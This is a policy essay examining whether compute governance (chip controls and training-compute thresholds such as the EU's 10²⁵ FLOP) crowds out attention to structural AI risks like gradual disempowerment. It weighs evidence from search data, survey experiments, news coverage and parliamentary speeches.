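# Does the focus on compute governance crowd out work on structural AI risk?

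## Compute governance, structural risk and what crowding out means

Compute governance is policy that acts on artificial intelligence (AI) through chips, data centres or the amount of computation used. Compute means computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Developers need it to train and run AI models. Governments have restricted exports of the most advanced chips, subsidised chip factories and public supercomputers, and placed legal duties on companies that train models with more than a set amount of computation. Supporters of those duties are mostly concerned about discrete catastrophes, which are large harms from an identifiable event, such as an attack made with AI or the loss of control of a model.

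AI may also do harm slowly, without misuse or malfunction, by changing the incentives of firms and states, the value of human labour and who holds power. Researchers call this structural risk. One version is gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. Some critics hold that the focus on compute crowds out work on such harms. This is a causal claim, so showing that structural risk gets little attention is not enough to establish it.

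### Why policymakers reach for chips

The standard account is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. It starts from the three technical inputs to an AI model, which are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information that anyone with a copy can easily share, but chips are physical objects, and the paper argues that four properties make them governable.

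Large clusters of chips are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and sits in an industrial building that needed permits and a power connection. But a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what runs inside it, and most large data centres also host work unrelated to AI.

Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can stop others from using it. While one job occupies a chip, another has to wait. Algorithms are harder to restrict. In the 1970s the US government tried to limit access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Quantifiability is the simplest of the properties. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, but nobody has a good unit for a research team's talent.

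Finally, the chips come from a concentrated supply chain, so a government with influence over any of its dominant firms also has influence over everyone downstream. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

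From these properties the authors derive three capacities that compute could give to policymakers:

- **Visibility** is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. Governments could require cloud companies to report very large training jobs, or keep an international register of AI chips.
- **Allocation** is the ability to influence which systems get built, when and by whom. Subsidised computing time for universities is the familiar case.
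- **Enforcement** is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule. A cloud company could cut off a customer who fails an audit. More speculative designs include chips that stop working when a licence expires, and training runs that start only once several parties have signed for them cryptographically.

The authors do not agree among themselves on which of these measures would be desirable, and many of the mechanisms still need basic research.

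Most product regulation deals with harmful use. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on AI deployment too, but think such rules inadequate against the most severe risks, for two reasons. First, regulators will never find every deployment, because a single copy of a trained model runs on comparatively few chips and people can share or steal the file. Second, even a small deployment can cause great harm. For example, a pathogen designed in one small session could spread anywhere. Regulators therefore need to act on development as well, and compute is the input to development that they can most easily trace.

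This argument concerns severe harms that spread quickly from a small source. It gives no reason to use control over chips against falling wages or a monopoly, so critics have some basis for their objection. But it concludes that rules on development should supplement rules on deployment, and the paper describes compute as "not the whole story of AI governance". Allocating compute also has no special link to catastrophe, since a government can use it to spread computing power more widely as readily as to slow a dangerous project.

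### FLOP and the training-compute threshold

The unit for counting computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the speed of a chip. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give an example that keeps the two apart. An Nvidia A100 processor has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. Run it for a week and it performs

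312 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1,000 such chips a full year. (Real chips run below their rated speed, so a real training run would need more of them, or longer.)

A training-compute threshold is the number of FLOP used in training above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the European Commission's online text of the provision as of July 2026. The Commission may also designate models on other criteria and amend the threshold.

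American rules have used a figure ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until it was revoked in January 2025. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, a term that generally means one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time (reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. It reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so compute alone doesn't determine a developer's duties. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

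Other thresholds serve different purposes. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as one sign that a model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them set thresholds, which include bans on training any model with more than a set amount of compute, between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP depending on the proposal.

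"Compute governance" covers two different activities, which Sastry and colleagues separate in a footnote. A government can govern the hardware, by licensing, tracking or subsidising chips. Or it can use the amount of training compute to sort models, and then impose duties, such as safety tests, that have nothing to do with chips. Threshold laws do the second. In practice they depend on trusting developers, because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. Ansari's later paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), describes today's compute governance as "a governance of training", because the legal thresholds apply to the compute used to train a model and not to the compute spent on using it.

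Heim and Koessler recommend training-compute thresholds as an initial filter for deciding which models regulators should examine. Training compute is cheap to measure, regulators can estimate it before a model exists, and it correlates with capability, but it is an imperfect proxy for risk. In a full regulatory framework, they say, most requirements should not depend on it. Used this way, a threshold would determine only a small part of AI law and leave room for other rules. Finding out whether legislators have used thresholds this way requires checking the legislative record.

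### Misuse, accident and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI*, a short essay by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), popularized the idea of structural risk. At the time, analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that a person does something wrong with the technology, such as faking a voice or a video for a phishing attack. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and hits something.

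Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this sorting left out a great deal. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI became good enough at processing sensor data for a state to track its rival's submarines and mobile missiles, the rival could no longer count on striking back. In a crisis, it would have a reason to escalate first, even if its motives were purely defensive. The resulting war might not involve a single AI system. AI would still have raised the risk of war, though nobody had misused it and nothing had malfunctioned. Zwetsloot and Dafoe see the same mechanism in the economy. If AI favours big companies by increasing returns to scale, markets drift toward monopoly; if it makes capital a better substitute for labour, workers lose their jobs.

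They propose asking what would happen if one person had behaved differently. Stopping the phisher or making the engineer more careful would prevent the harm, but in a structural case the risk would stay about the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep can be more useful than asking which event set it off.

Many real cases fit more than one category of risk. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, while the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was an accident caused by career and market pressures.

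In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author argue that structure is primarily a perspective on any risk, including misuse and accidents, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is "structural". They allow that some risks arise mostly from structural factors and that discussing these as a group can be useful. Other writers use blame to draw the boundary. In a discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that people say "structural" when no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. By that standard the Uber crash hardly qualifies, since one could fairly blame the engineers for a choice they made.

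Anyone who counts the laws, grants or research posts devoted to structural risk has to decide what the category includes, so two careful people could count the same material and get different totals.

Catastrophic risk, the opposite category, is defined much more precisely, at least in California. AGORA's text of SB 53 defines it as a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". Job losses spread over ten years could not meet that definition, however many people they hurt. The EU's term, systemic risk, differs from structural risk despite the similar name, because Article 51 ties it to a model's capabilities, while structural risk concerns the incentives of the people and institutions around the model.

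### What counts as crowding out

Work on one problem crowds out work on another when people do less of the second than they would have done without the first. Crowding out is hard to test for because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise.

A problem is neglected when few people work on it, whatever the reason. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described structural risk as neglected in February 2019, more than four years before Executive Order 14110, so the order's threshold cannot have caused the neglect they saw. They gave other explanations. Social scientists had been slow to take an interest in AI. Regulators lacked money and expertise. International norms need an agreed definition of the problem, agreed lines, a way to monitor them and the political means to punish whoever crosses them. All of these would hold back structural work even without compute governance. *What we're missing*,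 a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also argues that structural risks are neglected. It contrasts them with misuse and misalignment (AI systems that pursue aims their designers did not intend), where it describes promising developments in governance. Such a gap can open without work in either area affecting the other.

People also mistake a falling share for crowding out. An invented example shows the difference. A legislature holds 100 hours of AI hearings a year, 10 of them on structural risk. It then decides to hold 30 hours on compute. Without the compute hearings, structural risk would have kept its 10 hours. The table shows three ways the year could go.

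| | Total hours | Hours on structural risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the compute hearings | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Total stays fixed, every other subject loses in proportion | 100 | 7 | 7% |
| Total grows to make room | 130 | 10 | 7.7% |
| Interest spills over | 134 | 14 | 10.4% |

If the total is fixed at 100 hours, the old subjects have to fit into 70. Each keeps 70% of its time, so structural risk drops from 10 hours to 7. This is the only case in which crowding out occurs. If the legislature adds the 30 hours to the total instead, structural risk keeps its 10 hours and only its share falls. In the last row, the compute hearings make members curious about AI more widely, and they ask for 4 extra hours on structural risk.

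A fall in structural risk's share is consistent with crowding out but does not establish it. An observer who knew only that the share had fallen from 10% to between 7% and 8% could not tell whether structural risk had lost three hours or none. Many studies of AI policy measure shares of documents or funding because these are easy to count from the available records.

A fixed total doesn't guarantee a loss either, because the proportional cut was an assumption. Structural risk would lose no time if the committee took all 30 hours from the other 90, and all of its time if the committee cut it first. The result depends on which subjects the committee cuts, and in a real legislature that depends on which subjects have powerful supporters.

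The assumption about what would have happened without compute governance matters just as much. Suppose interest in structural risk had been growing, and the committee would have given it 15 hours if compute hadn't been on the agenda. If it stays at 10 instead, compute has crowded out 5 hours, even though a chart of the hearings would show no change. Or suppose the hours fall from 10 to 7 because the one member who cared about labour markets retired. The chart would then show a drop that compute didn't cause. Before-and-after comparisons are therefore weak evidence in either direction. Stronger evidence needs a way to estimate what would have happened without compute governance, such as a randomised experiment or a comparison with a similar legislature that never took up the subject.

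Even if the focus on compute governance were proven to reduce work on structural risk, we still wouldn't know whether the loss was worthwhile. Giving up three hours of work on structural risk for thirty on compute might be a fair trade or a terrible one, depending on what the hours achieve.

### Four channels, and evidence about the wrong thing

Hearing time is only one of the things that compute governance might use up. Crowding out could work through four channels, each with its own scarce resource:

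- **Public attention.** People who hear a great deal about catastrophe may worry less about harms that are already here.
- **The design of rules.** A legislator who picks training compute as the trigger for a law also picks which developers and which harms the law will reach.
- **Lawmaking.** Time and political goodwill spent on threshold laws may be lost to use-based rules, which apply because of what a system is used for, such as hiring or credit, whatever computation trained it. The same goes for remedies such as competition policy and labour law.
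- **Money and staff.** Funders have budgets, and a researcher who takes a job on chip verification is not studying labour markets that year.

The channels need not agree. Compute governance might leave public concern untouched and still draw off most of the young researchers.

All of them are hard to test because much of the available evidence concerns talk of AI catastrophe, or AI policy at large, which overlap only partly with compute governance. Much compute policy has aims other than preventing catastrophe. Sastry and colleagues observe that governments target compute mostly for geopolitical reasons, to keep their own countries competitive and to hold back adversaries. They put the subsidies to chip manufacturing in the American and European CHIPS Acts at $50 billion each, and neither act was a response to fears of losing control of AI. SB 53, a law about catastrophe, also sets up a consortium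 to plan CalCompute, a public computing resource. Conversely, much work on catastrophe uses no compute trigger. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models before release by agreement with their developers and without a statutory mandate, as Ansari notes in the hardware paper.

The mismatch weakens inferences both ways. If an experiment found that reading about human extinction makes people care less about biased hiring software, that would count against compute governance only to the extent that compute governance is presented to the public in terms of extinction, and a subsidy for a chip factory is not. If the experiment found no effect, compute governance could still crowd out other work, since export licences and factory subsidies take up officials' time and budgets whatever the public worries about.

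Some work on compute is also work on structural risk. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that excludability and concentration, two of the properties that attract regulators to chips, also make compute a means of state and corporate control. On its account, the organisations that control the compute also set the agenda for what gets built and evaluated, while academics, small firms and most countries work with far less. On this view, a hearing on who owns the data centres is about both compute and the distribution of power. In the earlier example of the legislature with a fixed total of hours, structural risk fell from 10 hours to 7. If 5 of the 30 compute hours dealt with ownership and access, structural risk received 12 hours that year, a gain of two hours instead of a loss of three.

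## Public attention: whether talk of catastrophe displaces concern about present harms

In the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, warnings about human extinction from AI spread from specialists into general politics. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause in training the most advanced models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed it.

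People who work on AI ethics, which covers harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and the treatment of workers, objected that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from damage AI was already doing. This is the distraction argument, and compute doesn't come up in its best-known versions.

### The distraction argument, 2023 to 2026

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said in June 2023 that a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, said the same month that a science-fiction narrative distracted people from problems they could start working on immediately. *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday and concluded, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." *Big bang, low bar*,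 a later reply to the editorial, quotes this passage.

Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, warned in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". This broader claim covers money and lawmaking as well as public opinion, so a survey of the public could not settle it.

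The British House of Lords agreed with the critics. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the Lords said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. But the near-term security risks they listed were all forms of misuse: cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. A legislature can therefore accept the distraction argument and still do nothing about structural risk.

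Of the critics, Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society came closest to naming a compute rule. Chen responded to Executive Order 14110 in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), two weeks after President Biden signed the order. He noted that it combined protections in housing, work and education with technical protocols for "frontier" models. He worried that labeling both as safety would narrow the remedies to standards and reporting requirements, and leave untouched the surveillance and the decline of worker power that make AI profitable. He compared this with the Truman administration's promise to Black Americans of a "right to safety" from mob violence. According to the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, that promise led to better-run police departments but left the larger system of punishment in place.

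The order's reporting requirement was based on a training-compute threshold, so Chen's complaint applies to part of compute governance even though he never mentions compute. His complaint also differs from the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, because he says those harms do get attention, but in a form that rules out structural change.

The strongest recent statements come from the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies. Its paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025) argued that speculative concerns about existential risk, together with talk of an arms race, were being used to justify a faster rollout of military AI that fell short of the standards long applied to nuclear systems. The "risk thresholds" in the paper's subtitle are limits on acceptable danger, not on FLOP. In autumn 2026,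 the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", according to the institute's summary of her remarks, and its senior director, Kate Brennan, urged a panel of experts to talk about real harms instead of abstract risk.

AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, takes a milder position. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to the outsized attention given to superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people in all areas) while existing models need governing.

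None of these critics blames compute thresholds, and AI Now itself works on physical compute. In April 2026 the AI Now Institute published a toolkit for state and local governments seeking to stop the expansion of data centres. In October it co-hosted an assembly at which New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a wider moratorium on building them. Since policy on data centres is a kind of compute governance, AI Now must be objecting to the use of extinction risk to justify governing compute, rather than to governing compute at all.

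"Present harms" and "structural risk" are also different categories. In a keynote reported in Futurism's *Fear and Loathing*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci complained that AI researchers were neglecting immediate problems such as chatbot addiction. "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction", she said. Mass unemployment is a structural risk, so by her account at least one structural risk was getting plenty of attention and was part of the distraction from present harms.

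### Finite attention and its missing step

Most versions of the argument assert that distraction happens without explaining how. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 *Noema* essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, one of the four a vice president at Google, does offer an explanation. They reason that governments can pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and individuals and institutions have limited attention. They add that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a society tends to focus on the same few subjects. They conclude that making extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" taking attention and resources from current concerns such as the effect of AI on workers.

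The conclusion also depends on the attention being taken from other AI problems. It could come from elsewhere, as with the legislature's hearing hours, and Richards and colleagues themselves expect that prioritizing extinction risk would also draw attention away from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration.

Attention to one danger of a technology may also make people curious about the others. Richards and colleagues partly concede this when they write that discussion of rogue superintelligence could usefully draw policymakers and the public to AI safety, though they fear it may backfire. Their point about cues also supports this possibility, because if people copy one another's interest in AI as a whole, a letter about extinction could enlarge the audience for a report on hiring software.

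They also claim that prioritising extinction may harm work on known risks, but that prioritising known risks doesn't harm work on extinction. Scarce attention can't explain this asymmetry, because an hour spent on bias can't be spent on extinction, and vice versa. Their separate belief that work on present problems also reduces the risk of catastrophe could explain it. Many people who worry about extinction would dispute that belief, so the disagreement about distraction depends partly on a disagreement about the risks themselves.

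Another version of the argument is that extinction talk makes AI sound powerful, which attracts hype and investment, which in turn draw effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, criticizes this argument premise by premise. According to the paper, a simpler explanation for why extinction talk and investment rose together is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused more people to worry about extinction. Distraction is hard to measure from trends over time because nearly everything connected with AI grew after November 2022.

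### Searches and followers in 2023

In late 2023, an analyst tried to test the distraction argument against data after finding that many people asserted or denied it but almost nobody had checked the evidence. The analyst worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the people concerned about extinction than to their critics.

The main analysis used Google search data from January 2022 onward. It assumed a simple causal model in which general interest in AI raises interest both in extinction and in other topics, such as algorithmic bias, and interest in extinction may also affect interest in those other topics. It estimated the effect of interest in extinction after adjusting for general interest in AI. The units are standard deviations, a measure of how much a series normally varies. The last column of the table gives the unadjusted change in search interest between the months before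 extinction became a prominent subject and the months after.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in extinction | 95% interval | Change in searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 | +0.3 |

The evidence for distraction is strongest for copyright and weaker for AI ethics. For algorithmic bias, the interval includes zero, so the data can't distinguish a small positive effect from none. Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, apparently rose with interest in extinction. Most effects for the fourteen topics and people tested were indistinguishable from zero.

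These findings depend on the assumption that nothing outside the model moves two of the series at once, which the analyst openly doubted. If a big copyright lawsuit happened to fall in a quiet week for extinction news, the coincidence would appear in the model as extinction talk suppressing interest in copyright. The analyst called the evidence weak, which seems right. It is also old, covering less than a year after the warnings of spring 2023.

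Follower counts on Twitter are also some evidence that the critics didn't lose their audience. Prominent critics gained followers at least as fast during and after the burst of extinction coverage as before it, and Whittaker, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and the linguist Emily Bender each saw a sudden jump around that time. But journalists who cover a frightening claim want someone to dispute it, and a reader who follows Bender for her views on extinction may have no interest in biased software.

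### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They used random assignment, which removes the problem of hidden causes, and preregistered their hypotheses, fixing them publicly before collecting data.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short lead texts, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would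 be.

The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. The P value in brackets is corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. A dash means the paper reports no estimate.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 people, US | Study 2: 3,000 people, US and UK | Study 3: 4,800 people, US |
|---|---|---|---|
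| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

As expected, the alarming headlines made people see AI as more capable of catastrophe, though the effect was weaker on a ten-point version of that question in Study 3 (+0.31, corrected P = 0.25). If the headlines also distracted people from present harms, the lower three rows would show negative numbers. Only one number there is negative, and it deserves more notice than the paper's title suggests. In Study 2, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

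Study 3 used the same question with a larger sample and found no drop. Its uncorrected P value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and none in Study 3 were. But for a British effect to explain the whole result, British ratings would have had to fall by more than 0.8 points, far more than any other effect of the headlines, so chance is the likelier explanation.

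Whichever headlines they had read, participants were more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. They rated immediate harms as more likely, and AI as more capable of causing them.

The finding has persuaded people, or at least confirmed what they already thought. Narayanan had once made the distraction argument. When the paper appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also said he saw no sign of distraction among the coalitions that lobby on AI policy, where the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work.

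For individual opinion after brief exposure, this is good evidence against distraction. It cannot be stretched much further, for several reasons.

On a rating scale, a participant can give every danger a ten, but the argument from finite attention is about what happens when concern can't grow for every danger at once. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants in the first two studies to rank outcomes, which does force a choice, but their published test of distraction is based on the ratings.

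When the first study ran in February 2024, Americans, including those in the comparison group, had already been exposed to a year of coverage about extinction. The experiments therefore measure the effect of five more headlines on people who have already heard the message. If the coverage of 2023 had lowered everybody's concern about bias, all four groups would have started from that lower level, and the experiment would not have detected the drop. A single session also cannot show how reading such headlines every week for three years affects a person.

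Legislators and officials, unlike survey participants, have to fit their concerns into a limited agenda. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, for example, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to the other harms, and they may well be right. Still, those three roundtables took up places on the agenda that could not go to other subjects, however worried the participants were about bias.

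The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how talk of catastrophe affects institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It discusses them alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, which is a weaker claim than the title of the paper reporting the experiments.

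### Which messages move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a message test from the United States, does make people choose between messages. It surveyed 1,063 people in October 2025 about what would make them act on AI, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the respondent chose the most and the least compelling. Each person answered 15 questions and so saw a given message about three times.

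Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did poorly, with existential risk last. The abstract says existential risk came last "across all demographics", which overstates the result a little, because it came fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, think extinction is a real danger and want a public movement that would lead to rules against it. They therefore had reason to hope that the extinction messages would work, which makes the poor result more credible. They advise campaigning on jobs and children instead, in the hope that the resulting laws, such as mandatory testing and independent audits, would also guard against catastrophe.

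The test suggests that Americans care too little about extinction for it to displace much else, but it doesn't measure displacement, since nobody checked whether reading about extinction made the jobs messages less compelling. Search data collected by Trippenbach and colleagues are consistent with this low concern. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, with a small peak when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news reports about a sixteen-year-old's death, so years of extinction warnings had evidently not stopped the public from caring about a present harm.

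The results for structural risk are mixed. Jobs, a structural subject, came first, but inequality, which is closer to the question of who holds power, did nearly as badly as extinction. Inequality and extinction are both large, diffuse concerns with no obvious victim, so inequality might have done badly even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. The focus groups revealed a further obstacle that compute governance did not create. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

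### Newspapers and parliaments

Extinction does not take up a large share of news coverage of AI, as we would expect if it had displaced other subjects in public debate. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to sort the harms reported in 12,385 of these articles into seven categories, and an article could fall into several.

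Socioeconomic and environmental harms, which include inequality and economic disruption, appeared in 37.3% of the American articles and 44.6% of the South African ones. Malicious use appeared in 31.1% of the American articles and a larger share elsewhere. System safety and failures, the category that includes extinction and loss of control, appeared in 20.0% of the American articles and at most 21.4% elsewhere. These figures overstate coverage of extinction because the category also includes ordinary unreliability, such as chatbots whose safeguards break easily.

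Human-computer interaction received the least coverage of any category, at 9.3% overall. It combines overreliance on AI with the loss of human agency, so it contains the news topic closest to gradual disempowerment. Disempowerment does therefore get little coverage, but most coverage has gone to economic harm and misuse.

Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only articles outside paywalls, about a sixth of those they had identified, and they did not track how each subject's share of coverage changed over time. Their figures describe the mix of coverage but can't show whether one subject displaced another.

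The mix is different where people argue specifically about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of such debates, counted 209 conclusions about existential risk, 120 about employment and 98 about human relationships. Someone who follows these debates closely could reasonably feel that extinction dominates, though 87 of the 209 conclusions about existential risk were optimistic and came from people explaining why they weren't worried.

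Parliaments matter more for policy, and the trend in their speeches goes against the idea that talk of catastrophe displaces concern about present harms. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, assembled 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find the speeches that connect AI or automation with work, and it agreed with their lead human coder in 97.8% of cases. AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of AI speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on AI and work therefore rose from about 2 in every 1,000 to nearly 6.

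Both the total and the share grew in the same years that governments held summits on catastrophic risk and adopted training-compute thresholds. Strong crowding out therefore seems unlikely, at least for this structural subject. A milder effect is still possible, because nobody knows how fast speeches about work would have increased otherwise, and Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about catastrophe.

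When members of parliament discussed AI and work, 55.2% of the responses they mentioned were coded as support for adoption and investment, 21.8% as regulation and restriction, 20.6% as training workers and 2.3% as compensating those who lose out. Compensation was rare even though the category included income support, redistribution, shorter working hours and a basic income. Speakers from governing parties were more likely than the opposition to present AI as an opportunity, after allowing for party family, country and year. In these debates, institutional remedies compete mainly with calls to adopt AI faster.

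## What a rule triggered by training compute can and cannot see

Public concern changes policy only when somebody turns it into rules, and a rule triggered by training compute could easily miss harms that depend on how many people use AI and whose work it replaces. Gradual disempowerment is the hardest harm for such a rule to cover, because it could happen without any one model doing anything dangerous.

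### Why being needed gives people influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company. Another is that none of these systems can run without human beings. The paper argues that this second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because it has always been there.

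In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Firms pay workers, workers spend their wages, and firms produce what workers want to buy. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and production shifts towards what those who now have the money want to buy. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that insists on human decision-makers will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster, so even managers who dislike the trend have a reason to follow it. Workers who expect AI to take over their field also have less reason to train, which makes replacing people even more attractive.

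States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and an automated army would not refuse orders the way human soldiers sometimes do. But Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, so the need for citizens' money can't be all that keeps a government responsive.

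Ideas that ruin the communities holding them have tended to disappear along with those communities. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep harmful ideas circulating without that limit.

In the mild version of the outcome, people stay comfortable, or even grow richer, but lose their say over what the economy and the state do. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until ordinary people struggle to afford necessities.

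Fixing one system can weaken another. For example, a popular remedy for job losses is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People could then still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer depends on them, which would make the political problem worse.

The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose fall into four groups:

- **Measurement.** Statisticians would track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of big corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the proportion of widely read or watched material that people still create.
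- **Limits on AI's influence.** Laws would require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict AI ownership of assets. Progressive taxes on AI revenue would pay for redistribution and subsidise human participation in key sectors.
- **Stronger human influence.** Proposals include faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and a requirement that AI output in areas such as law stay understandable to people.
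- **System-wide alignment.** This is basic research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could go on serving people.

They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because each one reduces economic value and gives an advantage to the firms and countries that ignore it. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They argue from economic reasoning and historical comparison, and offer no measurement showing that people have already started to lose influence.

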